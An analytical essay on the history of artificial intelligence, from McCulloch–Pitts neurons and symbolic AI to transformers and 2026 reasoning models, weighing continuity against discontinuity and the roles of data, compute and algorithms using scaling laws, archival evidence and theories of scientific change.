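# Continuity and Discontinuity in the History of AI, and the Roles of Data, Compute and Algorithms

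## The question and the history needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising faces, translating letters or proving theorems. Most of the prominent systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. These are programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, and the connections between units grow stronger or weaker as the program works through examples. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons in 1943, and by the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built a machine on that principle that sorted images. Yet in 2010 no machine could hold a conversation on any subject that came up, write a working program from a description in English, or solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems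 of 2026 can do all three. This report examines whether today's machine learning continues some seventy years of research or breaks with it, and what made the new abilities possible.

People who argue about whether the history of AI is continuous tend to treat several questions as one. The first is whether researchers still use the methods of earlier decades, and whether today's research community grew out of the earlier one. The second is whether performance improved along a predictable trend or in jumps. The third is how much of the improvement came from more computing power, from more and better data, and from better algorithms.

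The answers can differ, as they do for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort pictures into 1,000 categories, AlexNet got 15 percent wrong and the runner-up 26 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This was a jump in performance over that year's field, but much less of a jump in ideas, since both the type of network and the basic training method dated from the 1980s. It could therefore be right both to call deep learning decades old and to say it arrived suddenly in 2012. Researchers in the 1980s lacked millions of pictures from the web and cheap graphics chips to process them, so a good part of the credit may belong to data and hardware.

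### From cybernetics to reasoning models

McCulloch and Pitts's neurons became part of cybernetics, the post-war study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The name "artificial intelligence" came a little later, from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955). They wanted ten men to spend two months on the subject in the summer of 1956, and listed "neuron nets" as one of seven topics. They also gave an early answer to the question about causes, and it favoured algorithms. Computers of the day might be too slow and too small, they wrote, but the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of it.

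Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron followed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" in July 1958. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the machine had a 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

For the next quarter-century most of the field went another way. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules that people write, and after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of the perceptron in 1969 it had the textbooks nearly to itself. Its commercial peak was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules of thumb. XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC, began with 480 rules, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went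 Bust* (2024), and DEC put the savings from it and a related system at more than 40 million dollars a year. But somebody had to keep the rules current, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing so. Few companies could afford that. The market collapsed, and funding and interest went with it, in the slump that people in the field call the AI winter. (IEEE Spectrum also counts an earlier winter in the 1970s, which Haigh thinks never happened.)

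Meanwhile, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek had given up on writing rules of grammar. From the 1970s it used large bodies of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. IBM did not regard the project as AI. Machine-readable text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. According to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research around 1992. Over the same years, Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities turned much of the rest of AI towards statistics.

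Neural networks began to return in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised back-propagation, a method for working out how each connection in a network of several layers should change. Ten years later, a Bell Labs network was reading cheques in commercial machines. Interest then stayed modest until AlexNet. Almost every entrant in the next ImageNet contest used a neural network. Deep learning, or machine learning with networks of many layers, soon dominated the field.

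The decisive design for text was the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, which works through a sentence word by word. A transformer in training processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Its "attention" mechanism weighs how much each word matters to the others. Most large language models are transformers trained to predict text on a vast scale. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought them to the public in November 2022. Haigh compares the two eras in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) and finds both continuity and change. AI still needs the fastest computers and still has only a loose connection to human cognition. But training on masses of data has replaced rules that people formulate, and investors have replaced governments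 as funders.

Since 2024 developers have also trained language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, such as a correct sum or code that runs. *AI software progress*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that these reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that still uses the transformer but changes its attention mechanism to take in a million word-pieces at once.

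At the end of 2026 the strongest models converse, write and repair software, produce images, and operate computers over many steps. In February the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credited leading systems with gold-medal performance on Olympiad problems and expert-level scores on tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. It also judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The strongest models now do at least this well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set the record in mathematics, while Fable kept a lead in software engineering. Epoch AI also found that the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's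 programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections they came through, adds up the results, and passes a number on to the next layer. These strengths, called weights, make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change. The perceptron had 512 adjustable weights. In July 2026 Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the AI service Kimi, announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five billion times as many.

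Training a network means repeatedly giving it an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and slightly adjusting every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one. This general stage, which uses large amounts of text, is called pre-training. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes the model's behaviour. It includes the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models.

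The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1 to about 37 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, with a scoring rule. Loss can fall steadily while a benchmark score stays near zero and then rises quickly.

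### The scaling law and the compute rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute. The shape of the network, for a given number of parameters, hardly mattered. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

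$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of pre-training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the last term is the extra loss from the finite amount of training. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

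The original values were somewhat inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from a published chart, refitted the curve, and traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected values are $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. Hoffmann and colleagues had tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula with the corrected values gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling the parameters alone would cut the middle term to 0.064 and leave the last unchanged, which is why model size and data have to grow together.

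The refitted formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately use many more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the advice to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula poorly predicts the loss of runs much larger than those it was fitted to, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows. This matters for history because estimating how an old method would have performed at modern scale usually requires extrapolating this kind of curve.

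Researchers count training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The reasoning comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, a network with $N$ parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or $2N$ operations in total. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or $4N$. The total is $6N$ per token, and $6ND$ for $D$ tokens. The rule leaves out the attention operations whose number per token grows with the length of the text.

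DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked case because it has a catch. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle, so only 49 billion are active at a time. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, uses the active count for $N$ in such models. With 33 trillion training tokens, the sum is

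$$C \approx 6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

some 16 times what the rule gives for Chinchilla. Anyone who put in all 1.6 trillion parameters would overshoot by a factor of 33.

That figure covers pre-training only. In reinforcement learning the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write an answer, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and then the usual training compute, for a total of about $10N$ per generated token.

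### What counts as data, compute and algorithms

In arguments about the causes of AI progress, "compute" means the operations used in training, along with the chips, electricity and money they require. "Data" means the number and quality of the examples. "Algorithms" covers the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the recipe for post-training. Many estimates do not separate data from algorithms. Epoch AI, for example, counts improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques together as "algorithmic progress", though "software progress" would be more exact. Such progress is often measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

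Even with clear definitions, some advances fit more than one category. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and beat it on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. One could credit the extra text or, equally, an algorithmic discovery, since Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

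Synthetic data, examples that a model or simulation generates, takes compute to make and ingenuity to design. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, highlights a large pipeline for generating such data in its account of post-training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's own FLOP count can be small, but it understates the total because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into V4.

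Software tuned to a particular chip is perhaps the hardest to classify. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers wrote a kernel, the low-level code that runs on the chip, that overlaps calculation with the movement of data so that the hardware waits less. The total in $C \approx 6ND$ stays the same, but the chips finish sooner. Researchers will therefore record progress if they measure compute in chip-hours or dollars, but not if they measure it in FLOP. DeepSeek also stores some of V4's parameters as four-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that this does not raise the peak speed of the multiplications concerned on existing chips, but says it could in theory make them a third more efficient on future ones.

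## What archives, textbooks and memoirs show about the descent of deep learning

Histories of AI disagree about where deep learning came from partly because they begin in different years. IEEE Spectrum begins with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which makes symbolic AI the main line and neural networks a later competitor. A history that begins with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 makes networks the older idea and the decades of hand-written rules a detour. Pasquinelli takes this view in *From algorithmic thinking to thinking machines*, and holds that what people now call artificial intelligence was the rival of the field that had that name in the 1950s. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, goes back to about 1800, when Gauss and Legendre fitted simple formulas to data, and counts those formulas as the first neural networks.

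Pasquinelli's version is slightly too simple. The Dartmouth proposal listed neuron nets among its topics, and Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Minsky was at the workshop because of his early work on them. A larger problem is that choosing a starting date settles much of the argument before anyone examines the evidence. Historians make more progress on narrower questions, such as who published a method first, what students learned from their textbooks, and where the builders of neural networks trained.

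### What publication dates prove

The case for unbroken descent rests mainly on dates. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who leads a neural-network group in Lugano, Switzerland, has compiled many of them in a history with over 600 references. By his account, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had a working method for training networks of several layers in the Soviet Union in 1965. Two years later, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan trained such networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch.

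Back-propagation is the most important case. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986, but Schmidhuber credits the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish researcher who published it in 1970, and finds a precursor in control theory in 1960. Suppose a network has three layers with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the first two layers put out the numbers $h_1$ and $h_2$. To improve $w_1$, one has to know how the loss $L$ responds to it. The chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz had in 1676, gives the answer:

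$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial w_1}$$

Linnainmaa's method starts at the loss, works out $\partial L/\partial h_2$ once, and reuses it for every weight further back, so a single backward sweep yields the derivative for every weight. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would instead take as many runs as there are weights. Paul Werbos proposed using Linnainmaa's method on neural networks in 1982, four years before the famous paper "Learning representations by back-propagating errors".

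Other parts of AlexNet are about as old. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1979 had the layout of a convolutional network, in which some layers slide the same small filter across the image and others shrink the result. Fukushima had introduced the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, in 1969. Alex Waibel combined convolution with back-propagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's team developed the combination for images starting in 1989.

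The LSTM's origins are well documented because it came out of one laboratory. Schmidhuber recalls in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in his group, worked out in 1991 why networks that read long sequences learned so badly. The derivative for an early step is a product with one factor for every later step. A hundred factors of 0.9 shrink the error signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply it by nearly 14,000. The LSTM of 1997 gets around this with a memory cell that carries its contents forward almost unchanged, which keeps each factor close to one.

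These dates make it very hard to argue that the researchers of the 2010s started from new principles. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because an idea can be in print for decades and then occur to someone who has never seen it. Schmidhuber complains that several of the people who republished back-propagation in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, and he treats this as a failure to give credit. He may be right, but the citations would be missing whether those researchers borrowed the idea without acknowledgement or rediscovered it independently. To distinguish the two, historians need letters, records of who taught whom, shared code, or citation patterns like those that Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières later mapped.

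The LSTM's descent meets this standard, but some of Schmidhuber's other claims do not. One is that his group published a form of transformer, lacking only a normalisation step, in March 1991. The 1991 system, a "fast weight programmer", did learn to change its connections as it ran, and the mathematical resemblance may well be close. But the resemblance doesn't show that anyone at Google had the system in mind in 2017, and Haigh traces the attention mechanism to work on machine translation with neural networks. Haigh also says LeCun invented convolutional networks, while Schmidhuber credits Fukushima. Both positions are defensible, since Fukushima devised the layout and LeCun's team built the version that read cheques.

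Schmidhuber is also an interested party, since his history gives his own groups in Munich and Lugano a first claim to several of the field's best-known methods. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the past of machine learning and found that practitioners who write histories tend to give too much room to events close to themselves. The bias enters when the historian decides that an old method and a new one are "the same", so a history can be biased even if all its dates are right.

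I think Schmidhuber's best reply is that the dates matter even if nobody in California had read Linnainmaa, because they show a long delay that needs explaining.

By Schmidhuber's figures, computing was about a thousand times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970, and it became roughly a million times cheaper between the early 1990s and 2022. As late as 2010, many specialists believed that deep networks needed a preliminary stage of training. Schmidhuber's group then set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits with plain back-propagation, run on graphics chips. In that case, the old method was good enough once computing became cheap enough to run it.

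### The perceptron controversy

A popular explanation for the delay blames a book. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some very simple things. The smallest example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To get all four cases right it would need

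$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. An extra layer solves this problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the output fires only when the first unit is active and the second is not. The remaining difficulty was how to train these intermediate units.

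The theorem was correct, but it covered a narrow class of machines. Minsky and Papert's further judgment that extending the perceptron to more layers would prove "sterile" was an opinion. In a sociological study, Mikel Olazaran traced how the field came to treat that opinion almost as part of the theorem. For the doctoral thesis behind the study, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed participants in the United States in 1989. The thesis follows a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Researchers can interpret the same result in several ways while such a dispute is open, but once it closes, the winners' interpretation shapes researchers' training and funding decisions, and the losers find it harder each year to sound plausible.

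Olazaran (1996) argued that the official view, that the proofs required abandoning neural networks, grew out of symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their position, including their control of resources. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. Triple Ampersand (2020) distinguishes this "official-history mode" from the "research-area mode", in which the same dispute looks much less settled.

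Papert told a version of the story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, on the website Daily Papert. Two sister sciences live in harmony until "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, arrives with a fortune. The artificial sister wants the money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. The fable shows that a central participant knew the accusation about funding and thought it worth retelling, but it is poor evidence of anybody's motives.

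Textbooks are better evidence, because nobody wrote them to settle this argument. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, according to Communications of the ACM. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted textbook was by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory. It never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became its main rival, gave them two sentences. Rich wrote that many people had tried to build learning programs from random networks, and that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

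Haigh concludes that the major textbooks of the period were entirely symbolic. That fits the books by Winston and Rich, but the conclusion is too strong for all seven on the list, which includes a 1973 book on pattern recognition and scene analysis by Richard Duda and Peter Hart. Textbooks also record what teachers thought students should learn, which can lag well behind research or omit some of it. Haigh's evidence does establish that an American student could take a standard AI course around 1980 without learning that neural networks were a serious option.

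It is less clear that prejudice caused this. Olazaran follows a school of sociology which holds that a theory's technical superiority is the outcome of a closed controversy, and so cannot explain why the controversy closed. This approach helps historians avoid assuming that the winners deserved to win, but it also rules out in advance the plainest explanation, that networks of the 1960s did little and nobody could afford bigger ones. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that hardware was the obstacle. Conventional computers saved on expensive silicon by reusing one small processor, while a machine built as a large network would have needed a great deal of silicon working at once. On this view, Rich's dismissal was harsh but a fair report of results.

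Schmidhuber objects instead that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had dealt with the problem four years before the book appeared, and that research on deep networks was "alive and kicking" in the 1960s and 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking world. If so, Minsky and Papert cannot have killed the subject. Both objections are compatible with a more modest version of the suppression story, in which the book and the textbooks helped to shut neural networks out of American computer science departments. No one knows how much sooner deep learning would otherwise have arrived, but the cost of computing suggests less than twenty years.

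### Pattern recognition, statistics and speech

Neural network research could continue outside AI, in the field of pattern recognition. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh summarises in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that pattern recognition was a largely distinct research community from the start. Many of its members in the 1950s and 1960s described their work as pattern recognition or machine learning, and much of it took place in engineering schools. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, also described the two fields as separate. In a 1983 retrospective quoted in Haigh's *The History of AI*, he dated their split to 1955–65, when AI researchers chose problem solving over recognition.

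Pasquinelli argues that the traditions met earlier, in the perceptron. In his account, Rosenblatt's machine automated a kind of statistical analysis that psychologists had developed for data with many variables, and joined it to electromechanical engineering. *Histories of artificial intelligence*, by the historian Matthew Jones with Ali, Dick and colleagues, places AI within a broader history of management and power. Histories of this kind do not give the Dartmouth workshop a privileged place.

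IBM's speech research is the clearest example of an inheritance from outside. Xiaochang Li, a media scholar who has studied Frederick Jelinek's group there, quotes his joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later generalised the point. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks still described a strong emphasis on knowledge as common to almost all AI language programs. The assumption was that a program could parse "fruit flies like a banana" correctly only if it had been given the fact that fruit flies exist. IBM's program had no such facts and relied on word-to-word probabilities in a hidden Markov model.

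A language model of 2026 has the same basic task as Jelinek's system at IBM, and the same loss could be used to score both. But IBM's model was a table of transition probabilities, while a transformer is a neural network. Neural networks did not develop gradually from the older speech systems. In 2009 Hinton took a summer project to Microsoft, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a transcription system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. The problem, the way of scoring answers and the belief in using large bodies of text therefore came from speech research, but the neural network itself came from elsewhere.

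The best objection to the claim that deep learning descends from outside AI is that "outside" often meant a different department. People moved between departments, so some of them belong to both lineages. Hinton had trained in psychology and, at Edinburgh, in artificial intelligence, and he taught for a time at Carnegie Mellon, one of the three main centers of symbolic AI. Hart, who wrote the pattern-recognition textbook with Duda, had also helped create A*, a classic search algorithm of symbolic AI. In 1983 the two founded a company that sold expert systems.

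Neural networks revived gradually, and largely outside the elite AI laboratories. At Manchester, where Haigh studied in the early 1990s, the neural-network specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. The group's professor told Haigh in 1994 that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. The idea dated from 1943, but it seemed new to people who had come up through symbolic AI.

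### One name for different methods

In Haigh's account, the name "artificial intelligence" is the most continuous part of the story. Haigh argues that whether a technology gets the label depends more on who pays for it and where than on how it works. In the 1970s, for example, ARPA (as DARPA was then known) and IBM both worked on speech recognition. ARPA classed its programme as AI, but IBM did not class Jelinek's that way. A technology could also lose the label. After the crash of the 1980s, software firms kept selling automation based on hand-written rules but called it "business logic".

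People in neural networks also avoided the name "artificial intelligence". In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, and few accepted. A year before AlexNet, many of the people whose methods were about to take over the field did not want to belong to it, which counts against the view that today's AI community simply grew out of the earlier one. Neural networks were called AI again only later, which Haigh attributes more to the appeal of films and science fiction than to anything in the research.

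A critic could answer that the field kept its founders' aim along with the name. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and companies now pursuing artificial general intelligence have much the same ambition. Haigh grants the resemblance but doubts that the field passed the ambition down. According to Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks had dropped talk of human-like minds by the late 1970s, after the early predictions became embarrassing. Winston's aims in 1977 were to make computers more useful and to understand the principles behind intelligence. If Haigh is right, the founders' goal was later revived, much as their interest in neural networks was.

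Schmidhuber agrees with much of this. The *Annotated History* makes the most forceful case for old methods, but it also places modern neural networks closer to cybernetics than to expert systems and logic programming. He differs from Haigh mostly because he traces a long line of algorithms, whereas Haigh traces a field and its label and finds that what the label covered changed.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

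The label also affects how the history of AI's bad years is told. Many accounts, including IEEE Spectrum's, place the first AI winter in the 1970s, when governments lost patience. The usual evidence concerns funding in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council and the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose.

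Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, disputes this account. Lighthill's commission had a narrow purpose, to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and it is unclear that his report caused an international collapse. Haigh also looked for signs that the field had shrunk and found that it had grown. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. Membership grew roughly 23 percent a year between 1973 and 1978, a little faster than before Lighthill. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words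 in a large body of English text, after its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

Neither series measures funding, which is the main weakness of the argument. Joining an interest group was cheap, and according to SIGART's own bulletin, the AI world included many people in other fields who merely thought the research might be relevant to them. Subscriptions to the newsletter could therefore rise while laboratories lost funding. According to the podcast network TWiT, Haigh concedes that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon felt a funding "frost". Their laboratories had received large ARPA contracts without formal competition, so they had the most to lose.

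The few famous groups also produced the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Haigh suspects that this is how a bad decade for those groups came to be remembered as a bad decade for AI. The suggestion is persuasive, but confirming it would require a count of grants and posts at ordinary universities. All the figures so far would fit a "frost" at the top and growth elsewhere.

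Neural networks had trouble in the years after *Perceptrons*, but AI as a whole prospered, and symbolic AI was recruiting briskly. The common view of the book, which Triple Ampersand repeats, therefore needs correcting too. On that view, *Perceptrons* led to an AI winter, a decade and a half without AI research.

Haigh accepts that the later winter happened, and the same kind of evidence shows it clearly. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in the Ngram data as at its peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. The slump may have been partly Anglo-American, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. During the same years, the methods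 behind deep learning spread under other names. The conference now called NeurIPS began in 1987, as the expert-system market was failing, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference.

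## Whether deep learning was a paradigm shift: theories of scientific change tested on citations and interviews

Many researchers call deep learning's rise to dominance a paradigm shift, although its methods were old. The phrase comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who gave it a fairly narrow meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a paradigm is the set of exemplary results, methods and standards that a research community shares. In periods of "normal science", researchers extend those examples to new puzzles. Some puzzles remain unsolved, and if enough of these anomalies accumulate, researchers begin to doubt the paradigm itself, which Kuhn called a crisis. A crisis can end in a revolution, in which the community adopts a new paradigm. Kuhn also thought that old and new paradigms are partly incommensurable: their supporters mean different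 things by the same words and disagree about what a good solution is, so no neutral test can decide between them.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this made scientific change look irrational, and offered an alternative in 1970. In his account, several research programmes usually compete at once. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of lesser assumptions that they revise freely. A programme is progressive while these revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when the revisions only explain away failures. A scientist can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme for a while, because it may recover.

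Either account can fit almost any history if nobody says beforehand what would count against it, so it helps to turn them into tests.

| Test | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Old paradigm (Kuhn) | The field shared exemplars and standards beforehand | Rival schools competed all along |
| Crisis (Kuhn) | Researchers doubted the old methods before the breakthrough | The doubts came afterwards |
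| New exemplars and standards (Kuhn) | Researchers copied a new result and judged work differently | They kept the old yardstick |
| Departure (Kuhn) | The old methods lost their researchers | Old and new flourished together |
| Incommensurability (Kuhn) | The camps could not agree on a test | A common test settled the matter |
| Progress (Lakatos) | Supporters of the new programme predicted its successes | They explained them only afterwards |
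| Degeneration (Lakatos) | The old programme survived on patches | It was still producing new results |

### Two camps on a citation map

The usual candidate for the old paradigm is symbolic AI. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped its relation to connectionism, the neural-network tradition. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". They took the 100 authors these publications cite most and linked any two who are regularly cited together. An algorithm that looks for densely linked groups then split the network in two, with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon in one group and Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun in the other.

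The split is striking, but it does not exactly match the division between symbolic and connectionist methods, because co-citation groups authors who are discussed together, and those authors may be opponents. The symbolic side includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers who attacked symbolic AI, presumably because people who cite Minsky also cite his critics. The connectionist side includes Vladimir Vapnik, whose support-vector machines were the main rival of neural networks around 2000.

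For the chronology, the team used keywords to collect 65,522 symbolic publications (such as "expert system" and "Prolog") and 106,278 connectionist ones (such as "perceptron" and "deep learning"). They then plotted the ratio of cited works in the two collections from 1935 to 2005. Connectionism leads in the early years of cybernetics, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism again from the mid-1990s.

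The last part of this curve is odd, because a vision researcher the team interviewed remembers those years as a "colossal winter" for neural networks. The curve probably dates works by when they appeared, while the citations come from later papers, since nobody was writing about perceptrons in 1935. If so, the rise in the 1990s partly reflects the later fame of papers that had few readers at the time, and the early lead partly reflects the habit of citing McCulloch and Pitts.

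Cardon and colleagues interpret the history of AI as a return of "inductive machines". A person gives an inductive machine data and the desired answers, and the machine produces the program. In a symbolic system, a person writes the program, and the machine applies it to data to get answers. Cybernetic devices were inductive. Norbert Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor, for instance, repeatedly corrected itself by comparing its forecast of a flight path with the actual path. Symbolic AI dropped this connection to the outside world, and its programs reasoned about toy worlds, such as a few blocks on a table. Expert systems brought in knowledge of the real world as rules supplied by specialists. Deep learning then restored induction on a far larger scale.

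If this is right, neural networks were a rival programme from the start, which fits Lakatos's theory better than Kuhn's. But the scheme does not easily accommodate the statistical methods that came between expert systems and deep learning. Those methods were also inductive, and they make it doubtful that there was only one shift to explain.

### The standards changed in the 1980s

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), took from Kuhn the idea that a new paradigm brings a new vocabulary. They analysed some 12,500 papers in computational linguistics with a model that treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. The strength of topic $z$ in year $y$ is its average share of that year's papers:

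$$\hat{p}(z \mid y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{d \,\in\, y} \hat{p}(z \mid d)$$

Here $C$ is the number of papers from that year and $\hat{p}(z \mid d)$ is the share of paper $d$ that belongs to topic $z$. Work on probabilistic models begins to rise around 1988, while work on meaning declines steeply between 1978 and 2001. Of the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the new statistical topics, six were about speech or written by people who had published on it, which supports the view that these methods came into the field from speech recognition.

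The method has a weakness, since a change in the archive can look like a change in ideas. Speech recognition rises sharply between 1989 and 1994 because the archive includes a series of DARPA workshops from those years. The rise of probabilistic models lasted much longer. Hall and colleagues also concede that Kuhn had much larger upheavals in mind.

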